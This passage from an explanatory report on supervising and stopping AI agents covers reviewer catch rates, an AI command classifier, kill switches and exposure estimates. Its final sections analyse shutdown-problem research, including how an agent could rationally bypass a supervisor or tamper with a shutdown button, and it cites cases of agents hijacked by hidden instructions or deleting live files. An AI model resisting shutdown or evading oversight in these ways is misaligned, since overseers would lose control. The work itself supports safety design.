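Planting errors works well as a measurement, and the experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues depend on it. It is less certain that it keeps people alert. Between the two rounds of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though they may just have become better at the tasks. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this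 is thin evidence. If alertness fades that fast, however, an occasional planted error will mostly measure it and do little to maintain it.

Checking a sample of requests afterwards takes less work than reviewing them all, and the reviewer can take her time. Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person check long unbroken runs of approvals, and that teams rotate their reviewers, but they did not test either idea. Random sampling finds rare errors slowly. In the forty-agent company, if reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of errors, about eight bad requests a day get through. A perfect check of 1 per cent of each day's requests would find one of them about every twelve days. Sampling is useful for estimating how many errors get through and for exposing a flaw that repeats, but it happens after the payments have gone out.

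AI-assisted review has the most striking test result of the remedies. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and did no worse in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so adding their vetoes would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Six cases are few, but they suggest that the commands the classifier misses are also harder for people to catch.

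The comparison leaves out false refusals. The classifier would have scored 100 per cent by blocking everything, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. At one customer, about 10 per cent of sessions included a refusal, but that figure includes justified refusals. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The miss rate on these fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made changes. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because only about 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the latest models without it.

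All these tests concern programming, where dangerous commands are often easy to recognize. A forged change of bank details looks like a genuine one, and an AI reviewer with the same email and the same register may be no better than the supervisor at telling them apart. It could still do checks that people find tedious, such as comparing every new account number with the supplier's history, which would give the supervisor more time to call suppliers. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

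Supervisors may also shift their automation bias from the agent to the AI reviewer. If the screen shows that the reviewer has passed a payment, the supervisor may treat this as a reason not to look. Anthropic's testers judged the commands without seeing the classifier's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they can see it. A company can avoid some of this problem by having the supervisor record her own decision before she sees the AI reviewer's.

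### What an organisation should measure

Catch rates vary so much between tasks that a company needs its own figures. The most important is the share of errors caught, which is best measured with planted errors because nobody knows how many real ones got through. If the supervisor catches 7 of 10 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 per cent. At one planted error per working day, a single supervisor needs about five months to reach 100. The planted errors should include forged changes to bank details as well as wrong amounts, and the program must stop any that the supervisor approves from reaching the bank.

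False refusals need equal attention, because a supervisor can catch every planted error by refusing everything. The company should check a sample of the supervisor's refusals and count how many of the requests were legitimate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested 80 volunteers on both unsafe and legitimate requests. Each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens contained identical facts, but only one organised them around the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions. A finance department could compare two versions of its own screen in the same way before choosing one.

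A very short decision time can show that the reviewer didn't check the request. A supervisor who approves a change to a supplier's bank details in four seconds hasn't called the supplier to confirm it. Long times are harder to interpret because they may include waiting. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers commented less while the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code was waiting in a queue. The program should record how long a request is open on the screen separately from how long it waits.

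Finally, the company should compare these figures at different workloads. It could place half of the 100 plants early in a shift and half after the fiftieth request. Fifty in each group are enough to detect a drop of about 20 percentage points, but not a drop of five. If the supervisor catches 80 per cent early and 50 per cent later, the company has a reason to limit how many requests she handles in a shift. Requests above the limit can go to a colleague or wait until the next day, and if too many are waiting, the company is running more agents than it can supervise.

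## Stopping an agent that is already running

Some bad payments will get past even a careful reviewer. Once the payments supervisor realises that the agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, she has to halt the agent itself, not just veto the next payment. But an agent has several parts, often on different companies' computers, and some can keep running after others have halted.

### What a stop can act on

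| What the operator halts | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's run | New requests from the model | The agent program carries out requests it already has, and may start a new run |
| The agent program | The conversion of requests into actions | Background jobs that the agent started, and access keys that still work |
| Its access rights | Use of the bank, the mailbox and the supplier register | Work on the agent's own machine, and sessions that are already open |
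| Its network connection | All traffic to and from that machine | Local work, such as deleting files, and anything running elsewhere |
| Its sub-agents | The work it passed to other agents | The main agent, which may start new ones |
| Work queued elsewhere | Payments or emails that have not yet gone out | The agent, which can refill the queue |

For the payment agent, the best first step is usually to withdraw its access to the bank. Perez points out that ordinary measures such as revoking an access key or closing an account will halt the agent program whatever the model produces. The bank enforces the withdrawal, so it works even if the supervisor doesn't know what the agent is doing. It also covers any sub-agents that use the same key.

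Withdrawing access may not take effect immediately. Many services issue temporary access tokens and may accept them until they expire, even after the company has revoked the key used to obtain them. If the agent sends 30 payments a minute, a token with an hour left could allow 1,800 more payments, and one with five minutes left could allow 150.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. It recommends short-lived credentials where possible and a separate identity for each agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Without a separate identity, stopping an agent can also stop unrelated work. If a payment agent shares an account with payroll, for example, the supervisor can't stop the agent without also stopping wages.

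Anthropic had a similar problem on a much larger scale in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting network access and the agent's communication with the computers that run the model. It advises keeping those computers separate from the ones that execute the agent's actions, where possible. With this separation, if the agent program stops responding to commands, the operator can still disconnect it from the model, and the program will soon run out of requests to carry out.

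Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that companies should make it easy for outsiders to recognize their agents' activity as theirs. Outsiders may notice a fault first. Hugging Face did in July, but it couldn't ask OpenAI to halt the attacking agents because it didn't know whose they were.

### Abrupt and orderly halts

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts its power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. These categories work well for AI agents if "power" is taken to mean access rights, because an agent without access rights can't move money.

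A category 0 stop cuts the payment agent's access immediately, even in the middle of an instruction. In a category 1 stop, the agent accepts no new requests, finishes or reverses the current one, and then gives up its access. A category 2 stop pauses the agent but keeps its access and working memory intact, so the supervisor can inspect it and let it continue.

The pause is the most convenient of the three but the weakest, because one mistaken click restarts the agent with all its powers. Machine-safety standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. The same rule makes sense for an agent with a fault that nobody understands yet.

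Stopping an agent abruptly can itself do harm. Suppose the agent is moving 6,000 supplier records from an old accounting system to a new one in batches of 100, deleting each batch from the old system before writing it to the new one. If the supervisor cuts its access between the two steps, 100 suppliers are in neither system. If the agent writes each batch before deleting it, the same interruption leaves 100 suppliers in both systems, and the company may pay them twice. Writing first is better because staff can find and remove duplicates, but letting the agent finish the batch is better still.

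Databases offer partial protection through transactions, which apply all of a group of changes or none. If the agent loses access halfway through, the database returns to its earlier state. But a transaction normally covers a single database, and this migration involves two. Perez notes that many deployed agents lack such safeguards.

An orderly stop takes time and relies on parts that may be faulty, so the agent program should carry it out without consulting the model and within a deadline. If the program hasn't finished the batch within 30 seconds, it should lose its access anyway. Waiting 30 seconds is worthwhile for a migration. But if the agent is paying fraudsters at 30 payments a minute, that wait would let another 15 payments through, so an abrupt halt is better.

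Passenger trains combine an immediate stop with one the driver can delay. According to Perez, pulling the alarm on a current British train applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

A halted system is safe only if it stays safe without anything the operator has switched off. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, causing a fire and explosions that killed 47 people.

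Stopping an agent can release payments that it was holding back. Suppose the agent holds suspicious payments by renewing a one-hour block on each of them. If the supervisor halts the agent, the blocks expire within an hour and the payments go out. The payment service should therefore maintain each block itself until a person lifts it.

Engineers often design chemical plants so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book similarly required a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then received no further signal to treat the silence as a danger signal. A payment service could apply the same principle to an agent by accepting its instructions only while a system the agent can't control sends a fresh go-ahead every minute. Payments would then stop if that system failed.

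### How much gets through

The operator can estimate how many actions an agent will complete before a stop takes full effect:

**exposure = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) + work in flight**

Suppose a larger company's agent makes 30 payments a minute. Staff need four minutes to notice a fault and three to decide on a stop, and the stop takes one minute to work. Another 60 payments are already waiting at a payment service outside the agent's control. In total, 30 × (4 + 3 + 1) + 60 = 300 payments go out. All 300 are wrong if the fault affects every supplier, and about 15 are wrong if it affects one supplier in 20.

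Detection within four minutes is optimistic outside office hours. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. If detection takes 60 minutes instead of four, the exposure rises from 300 payments to 1,980. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC also warned in earlier guidance that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

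The supervisor can realistically decide within three minutes only if she can act on her own authority. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says in Professional Security that somebody must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". Even clear authority may not be enough. Perez cites aviation research showing that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so. It probably helps to give the supervisor a written threshold, such as three complaints from suppliers within ten minutes, so that she doesn't have to judge under pressure whether to stop the agent.

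An automatic trigger shortens the time needed to detect a problem and decide to stop the agent. It might halt the agent whenever more than five payments in a minute go to accounts that changed that day. If detection and decision take 30 seconds and the stop still needs a minute to work, the agent runs for another 1.5 minutes. At 30 payments a minute, with 60 more in the queue, the exposure falls to 30 × 1.5 + 60 = 105 payments. More than half of these are in the queue, so the next improvement is to make queued payments cancellable, which would reduce the exposure to 45.

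When an agent drifts gradually, a trigger may work before harm occurs. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. This is promising, but a high catch rate is useful only if the monitor flags few harmless runs.

The trigger in the example prevents 195 payments per fault. If all of them would have been wrong, at an average loss of €400, it saves €78,000. A false alarm that holds payments for two hours delays 3,600 of them. At 50 cents each for late fees and staff time, that costs €1,800. The trigger is worthwhile if there are at most 43 false alarms per real fault. But if only one payment in 20 would have been wrong, it saves €3,900, and three false alarms per fault cost more than that.

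Emergency stops were prone to false alarms long before AI. The British rail operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or almost 19 minutes each. Staff who often see the same alarm can also come to expect a harmless cause. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a common, long-standing problem. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

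Matching the response to the strength of the evidence can reduce the disruption caused by stopping an agent. Weak evidence could trigger a short pause, and strong evidence could withdraw the agent's access. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a similar NCSC framework for automated cyber defence, which estimates the risk of each defensive action and identifies the lowest-risk ones for automation. By that standard, a company could safely automate a ten-minute hold on supplier payments, but a person should probably decide whether to revoke every access key in the finance department.

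### Kill functions in financial trading

Financial firms already have to be able to stop fast automated systems. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any trading venue it is connected to. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be in constant contact with the people who do. Its monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

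In the exposure formula, the alerts shorten detection and the staffing rule shortens the decision. The kill function reduces the work in flight by cancelling orders already at the exchange. If the firm only switched off the algorithm, other traders could still accept those orders. Because the firm can trace each order to an algorithm, it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The kill function doesn't reverse completed trades.

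The precedent applies best to actions that take effect after a delay. Exchanges let traders cancel waiting orders, but a sent email is gone, and an instant payment settles within seconds. A company can add a delay by holding every payment for ten minutes in a queue it controls. In the example, staff need eight minutes from the start of a fault to halt the agent. All 240 payments from those eight minutes are then still in the queue, and the company can cancel them. Suppliers receive their money ten minutes later, but few of them will notice. If staff take an hour to notice the fault, however, the company can cancel only the payments from the last ten minutes.

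### Who gives the order

An agent that obeys any order to stop is also a risk. Perez sees this failure in a case from *Agents of Chaos*, where an agent shut itself down and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. In a finance department, a fraudster could stop an invoice-checking agent with a fake order, then send a forged invoice to the clerk who takes over.

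Each additional identity check delays a genuine stop, so a company can ask for less proof when the intervention is easy to undo. For example, any clerk could pause payments for two hours from their own login, a supervisor could withdraw the agent's access, and restarting the agent could require two people. California divided authority similarly at oil refineries after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

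The stop order should go to the system that controls the agent's access, and the agent shouldn't be able to change that system. Outsiders may also try to tamper with it. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the emergency shutdown controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The person who orders a stop also needs to see that it is working. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled Underground carriage pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they noticed little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a supervisor who presses "stop" and sees no change may ask IT to unplug the server, which would turn an orderly halt into an abrupt one. The screen should confirm that the order has arrived and show which parts of the agent have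 halted and how many payments are still on their way.

### The stand-down drill

A company can't be sure it can stop an agent until it has tried. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. It argues that agents should have no system access until they pass, and that agents that work together should be tested together. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do things as a group that individual tests would miss.

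Taken literally, the proposal is circular, because an agent without access to any systems can't demonstrate that its access is gone. The company can solve this by running the drill on a copy of its systems with a test account at the bank. While the payment agent and its sub-agents are working through a batch, the supervisor receives a planted complaint from a supplier, and someone times how long she takes to notice it, decide and halt the agents. Technicians then try the agents' old access keys, search for background jobs, and check the test account an hour later for late payments. The company can use these measurements in the exposure formula instead of guesses.

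The SANS Institute suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did this "for real rather than on paper". It also recommends picking a random service account (a login that a program uses) and timing how long it takes to find out what the account can reach. A company that needs a day to find out can't confidently withdraw an agent's access in four minutes.

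Ten successful drills don't prove much statistically. A stop that fails one time in four would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time. A drill also tests only the faults its designers thought of, and an agent with a real fault may behave differently. But even when the technology works, drills give people practice in using it.

In February 2026, a man was fatally trapped in an escalator near Boston. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. A single case doesn't prove that the campaign made the difference, and riders may have remembered the news of the death. Either way, riders' knowledge of the button probably helped more than its presence.

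### Evidence and restart

Halting an agent can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The agent program may hold the model's latest input and its pending requests only in memory, so switching off the machine erases them. It's better to withdraw the agent's access first, then cut its network connection, and copy the memory, the logs and the queue before shutting anything down. Cutting the network may interrupt the transfer of logs to other systems, so the machine needs to keep its own copy.

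The most important records should be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. Otherwise an agent that follows a stranger's order to delete its files also deletes the record of what it did. The SANS Institute asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. For the 300 payments, the bank's records would provide an independent check.

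Aviation offers a good model for restarting a stopped agent. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 on preliminary evidence, before investigators had established the cause of two crashes. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The fleet's return depended on proof that the risk was gone. Perez notes that the order set no return date and didn't require the accident investigation to be finished first.

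Before the payment agent restarts, the company should compare all 300 payments with the bank's records and correct any wrong account numbers. It should fix the fault or block the affected type of action, and then test the agent with the invoices and emails that caused the trouble. It should also give the agent new access keys. The program should discard the old queue and rebuild it from current data, because resuming it could repeat payments the bank has already made or send more money to the wrong accounts.

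After a two-hour halt, 3,600 payments are overdue and suppliers will be asking for their money, so the company may be tempted to run the agent at double speed. That would raise the exposure from 300 payments to 540 just when confidence in the agent is lowest. If the agent instead restarts at three payments a minute, only 24 payments, plus any already in the queue, would go out during an eight-minute response. Staff can pay the most urgent suppliers by hand. Preferably, the person who approves the restart should not be responsible for clearing the backlog.

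### What stopped harmful systems in the past

Perez has made the most detailed attempt to find out whether anyone stops harmful AI systems in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had registered in advance, but he registered it after reviewing the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

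In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. His definition is strict, because withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as one without a stop. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

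| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Built-in cut-offs, which are what most people mean by a kill switch, account for 13 per cent of the stops. Perez also examined the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop existed, though one would have been possible. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126.

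The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which he defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases involving them. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another system. Six incidents are far too few to show that companies using agents to pay invoices should worry more about building stop controls than about deciding who may use them.

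Sometimes the missing technology was a way to detect danger rather than a switch. Perez cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The car had brakes but could not recognise the danger in time. Similarly, a company that can withdraw a payment agent's access in a minute can still lose a great deal of money if nobody notices the fault for an hour.

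The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in 91 per cent of cases on whether to keep an incident, in 80 per cent on what stopped the system, and in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases belong to one category. This is a fair defence of the second figure, since 80 per cent of incidents had no stop, but a weaker defence of the third, since the largest category there has only about half the cases.

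Perez does not report how well the models agreed on which gaps were legal and which were technical. That division also depends on his decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. He examined 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the coding in five. The breakdown by autonomy was exploratory, and the models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

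The database contains only publicly reported incidents, most of them recent, and is biased towards visible harms such as deepfakes. If a cut-off halts an agent before it does any damage, there is usually nothing to report. The study therefore probably understates how often built-in cut-offs work, and it can't show that stop controls fail 80 per cent of the time. It is better evidence that, when a harm became public, the system had usually finished running without anyone stopping it.

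### Whether a stop comes too late

That finding supports the common objection that people use kill switches only after the damage is done. The Claude Code script that deleted a developer's live files would have finished before most people could stop it. The standard remedies in computer security are preventive. Perez notes that OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software risks, recommends narrow permissions and human approval for systems with too much freedom to act, and that neither halts a system already running.

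Stopping a running agent comes too late for harms that occur in a single step, such as one payment of €18,400 to a fraudster. Only an approval gate or a cap would have helped in that case.

A stop prevents more of the damage when an error repeats than when it happens once. At 30 payments a minute, a fault that continues through an eight-hour day affects 14,400 payments. If an operator stops the agent after eight minutes, only 240 payments go out, and the company avoids about 98 per cent of the damage. Preventive rules can't replace the stop here, because somebody has to foresee a fault to write a rule against it. An agent that misreads a new invoice format may stay within every cap while it gets thousands of small payments wrong.

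The stop still depends on prevention. Each term in the exposure formula is easier to control if the company has already limited the agent's speed, given it a separate identity and made its queue cancellable. Exposure becomes harder to control if the company relaxes those limits because it has a stop button. If it raises the rate from 30 payments a minute to 300, an eight-minute response lets through 2,400 payments even with an empty queue.

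Perez also wants organisations to prepare for a stop that fails or comes too late, with backup ways to halt a system and measures to contain and repair the harm. For the payment agent, one backup could be a phone line to the bank, which can block the account if the company's own access system is down.

The finance department also needs a way to pay suppliers without the agent. If staff can make urgent payments by hand, a false alarm inconveniences them for an afternoon. Otherwise, stopping the agent may mean missing payroll or losing electricity, and the supervisor will hesitate for much longer than three minutes.

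## Why an agent may accept or resist being stopped

An agent that picks whatever steps best complete its task has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if it has no survival instinct, because stopping it would prevent it from finishing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, an agent assigned to pay invoices can't pay them after it has been stopped.

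Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the argument is incomplete because an agent can have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. If that goal has enough weight, the agent loses more by resisting the supervisor than by leaving invoices unpaid. Researchers have therefore tried to identify which goals and beliefs would lead an agent to accept a stop. In this work, words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand for how a system behaves.

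### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the payment agent could pay a supplier early to get a discount. In arbitrary units, the payment is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, perhaps because the company needs the cash. Paying at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A supervisor who never makes mistakes would allow the good payments and block the bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

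If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good payments and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e, or:

**7 − 13e**

This is more than 1 only while e is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Pays at once | 1 |
| Defers to a supervisor who never errs | 7 |
| Defers to a supervisor who errs 20% of the time | 4.4 |
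| Defers to a supervisor who decides by tossing a coin | 0.5 |

An agent has a reason to accept a stop if it is uncertain about the value of its action and the human is reliable enough, because the human's decision to stop it is then evidence that the action was bad. A stop caused by a coin toss or a power cut gives no such evidence, so the agent gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to either.

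The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the human has to be for deferring to be the better choice. If the payment is good with probability 0.99, paying at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the supervisor's error rate. Deferring is then better only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the agent is certain, any chance that she errs makes bypassing her the better choice. Confidence is sometimes justified, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

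For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, they derive a general formula for the incentive to defer, Δ:

**Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)**

Here μ is the average value the robot expects, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if Δ is positive, and uncertainty favors deferring only if her decisions depend on whether the action is good.

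This gives a company another reason to worry about careless review. Suppose the supervisor misses 86.4 per cent of bad payments, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and wrongly blocks a share f of good ones. In the first example, deferring is worth 7 × (1 − f) − 6 × 0.864, which is more than 1 only if f is below about 12 per cent. If she blocks a larger share than that, an agent of this kind has a reason to bypass her.

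People can also seem less reliable than they are. Developers often train models on human choices between two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently the next time. A system that learns from her choices will treat this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The paper proposes letting people answer that they can't compare the two.

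Developers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

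Private information can also affect whether an agent accepts a stop. The payment agent may have read emails that the supervisor hasn't, while she may know that the supplier is in trouble. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will accept a stop more readily if its supervisor is better informed.

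### Interruptions that distort learning

The off-switch game describes an agent that already has its goals. A different problem arises if the agent is still learning while people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Because it rains half the time, going outside yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

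The owner chose the right rewards, but the interruptions changed what the robot learned from those rewards. In the same way, a robot might learn to avoid the person with the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such a learner has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

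Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways for a program to learn the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next. They differ in the second part:

- Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it.
- Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose a payment agent has prepared a batch. Its best next action is to send the batch, which is worth 10, but the supervisor makes it wait, which is worth 0. Q-learning still credits the preparation with the 10, reduced slightly because it comes later. Sarsa credits the preparation with 0, so after enough interruptions the agent learns that preparing batches has no value. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it.

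The proofs in "Safely Interruptible Agents" assume that the agent can keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't be certain from the start. The paper also leaves open whether its result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This gap is serious for today's agents because reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses such methods.

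The theory also doesn't cover planned stops. If the company halts its agent every night at 2 a.m., the agent should plan for that and not start a batch at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution, since their method teaches the agent to ignore interruptions.

### The shutdown theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks whether an agent can be both useful and easy to shut down. Such an agent would shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

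His first theorem concerns an agent that can change the chance of a shutdown without giving anything up. Suppose the supervisor will press the button with probability 0.3 if the agent doesn't interfere, and the agent could lower this to 0.1 or raise it to 0.6. An agent that prefers to keep running will lower the probability, and one that prefers to shut down will raise it. The theorem has six conditions, most of which seem harmless. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of a better outcome.

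This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem shows that such neutrality is rare. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. That gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is neutral between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run, because it prefers the long run with three facts to the one with two. The agent will therefore usually have some preference about the button.

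The third theorem says that an agent that accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This is worrying because patience makes an agent useful. A payment agent with no patience would never spend time checking an invoice to avoid a problem next week.

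Thornley uses the theorems to identify assumptions that an agent could be designed to violate. One obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts that developers could be confident that this dislike was strong enough and covered every form of tampering, since they can't yet reliably predict or explain what their systems do.

Thornley is exploring agents that can't rank every pair of outcomes. A person may be unable to choose between two careers, even if one paid €100 more. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps between short and long runs could still prefer finding five facts to finding four in runs of equal length, so it would do its work well. But it would have no preference about how long it runs, even if one of the runs became slightly better.

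This proposal assumes that developers can train such gaps into an agent without making it much less useful. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. A lack of preference also removes only one reason for tampering with the button, and the agent could still interfere with it by accident.

### Priority for the stop command

An agent may prefer to continue and still stop when asked. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it on command. Benavoli and colleagues base their solution on a similar idea, making the agent's preference for stopping depend on the instruction and giving the instruction priority over every other goal.

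Ordinary weights aren't enough to make an agent obey a stop. Suppose the payment agent earns 100 points for obeying and one point for each invoice it pays. With 150 invoices left, it scores more by carrying on. If the company raises the reward for obeying to 1,000 points, the agent still scores more by carrying on when 1,001 invoices are left.

Benavoli and colleagues avoid this with a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop command, and considers invoices only to break ties. Obeying with no invoices paid therefore ranks above disobeying with a million paid. Mathematicians call such values non-Archimedean because no number of small gains adds up to the larger one.

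The agent has to give priority to following the command, not to being switched off, or it would switch itself off at the first opportunity. The solution therefore assumes that the agent has learned to prefer stopping when the supervisor says "stop" and running when she says "carry on". Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to learn from preference data.

Strict priority also causes a problem when the agent is unsure whether it has been told to stop. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that it missed a stop order, checking for the order takes priority over paying any number of invoices, so the agent may never pay one. A developer could have it ignore very small probabilities, but then the priority would no longer be strict. Strict priority would also let a forged stop order override all the agent's other work.

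### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down. It can't reach the shutdown button at first, so it does the work people want from it as a secondary goal. If it becomes much more capable than its developers expected, it reaches the button and shuts itself down.

He proposes two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, which is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. If the developers worry that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when anyone visits it, and tell the AI about the page. If the AI then gained web access, it could immediately achieve its goal of being shut down.

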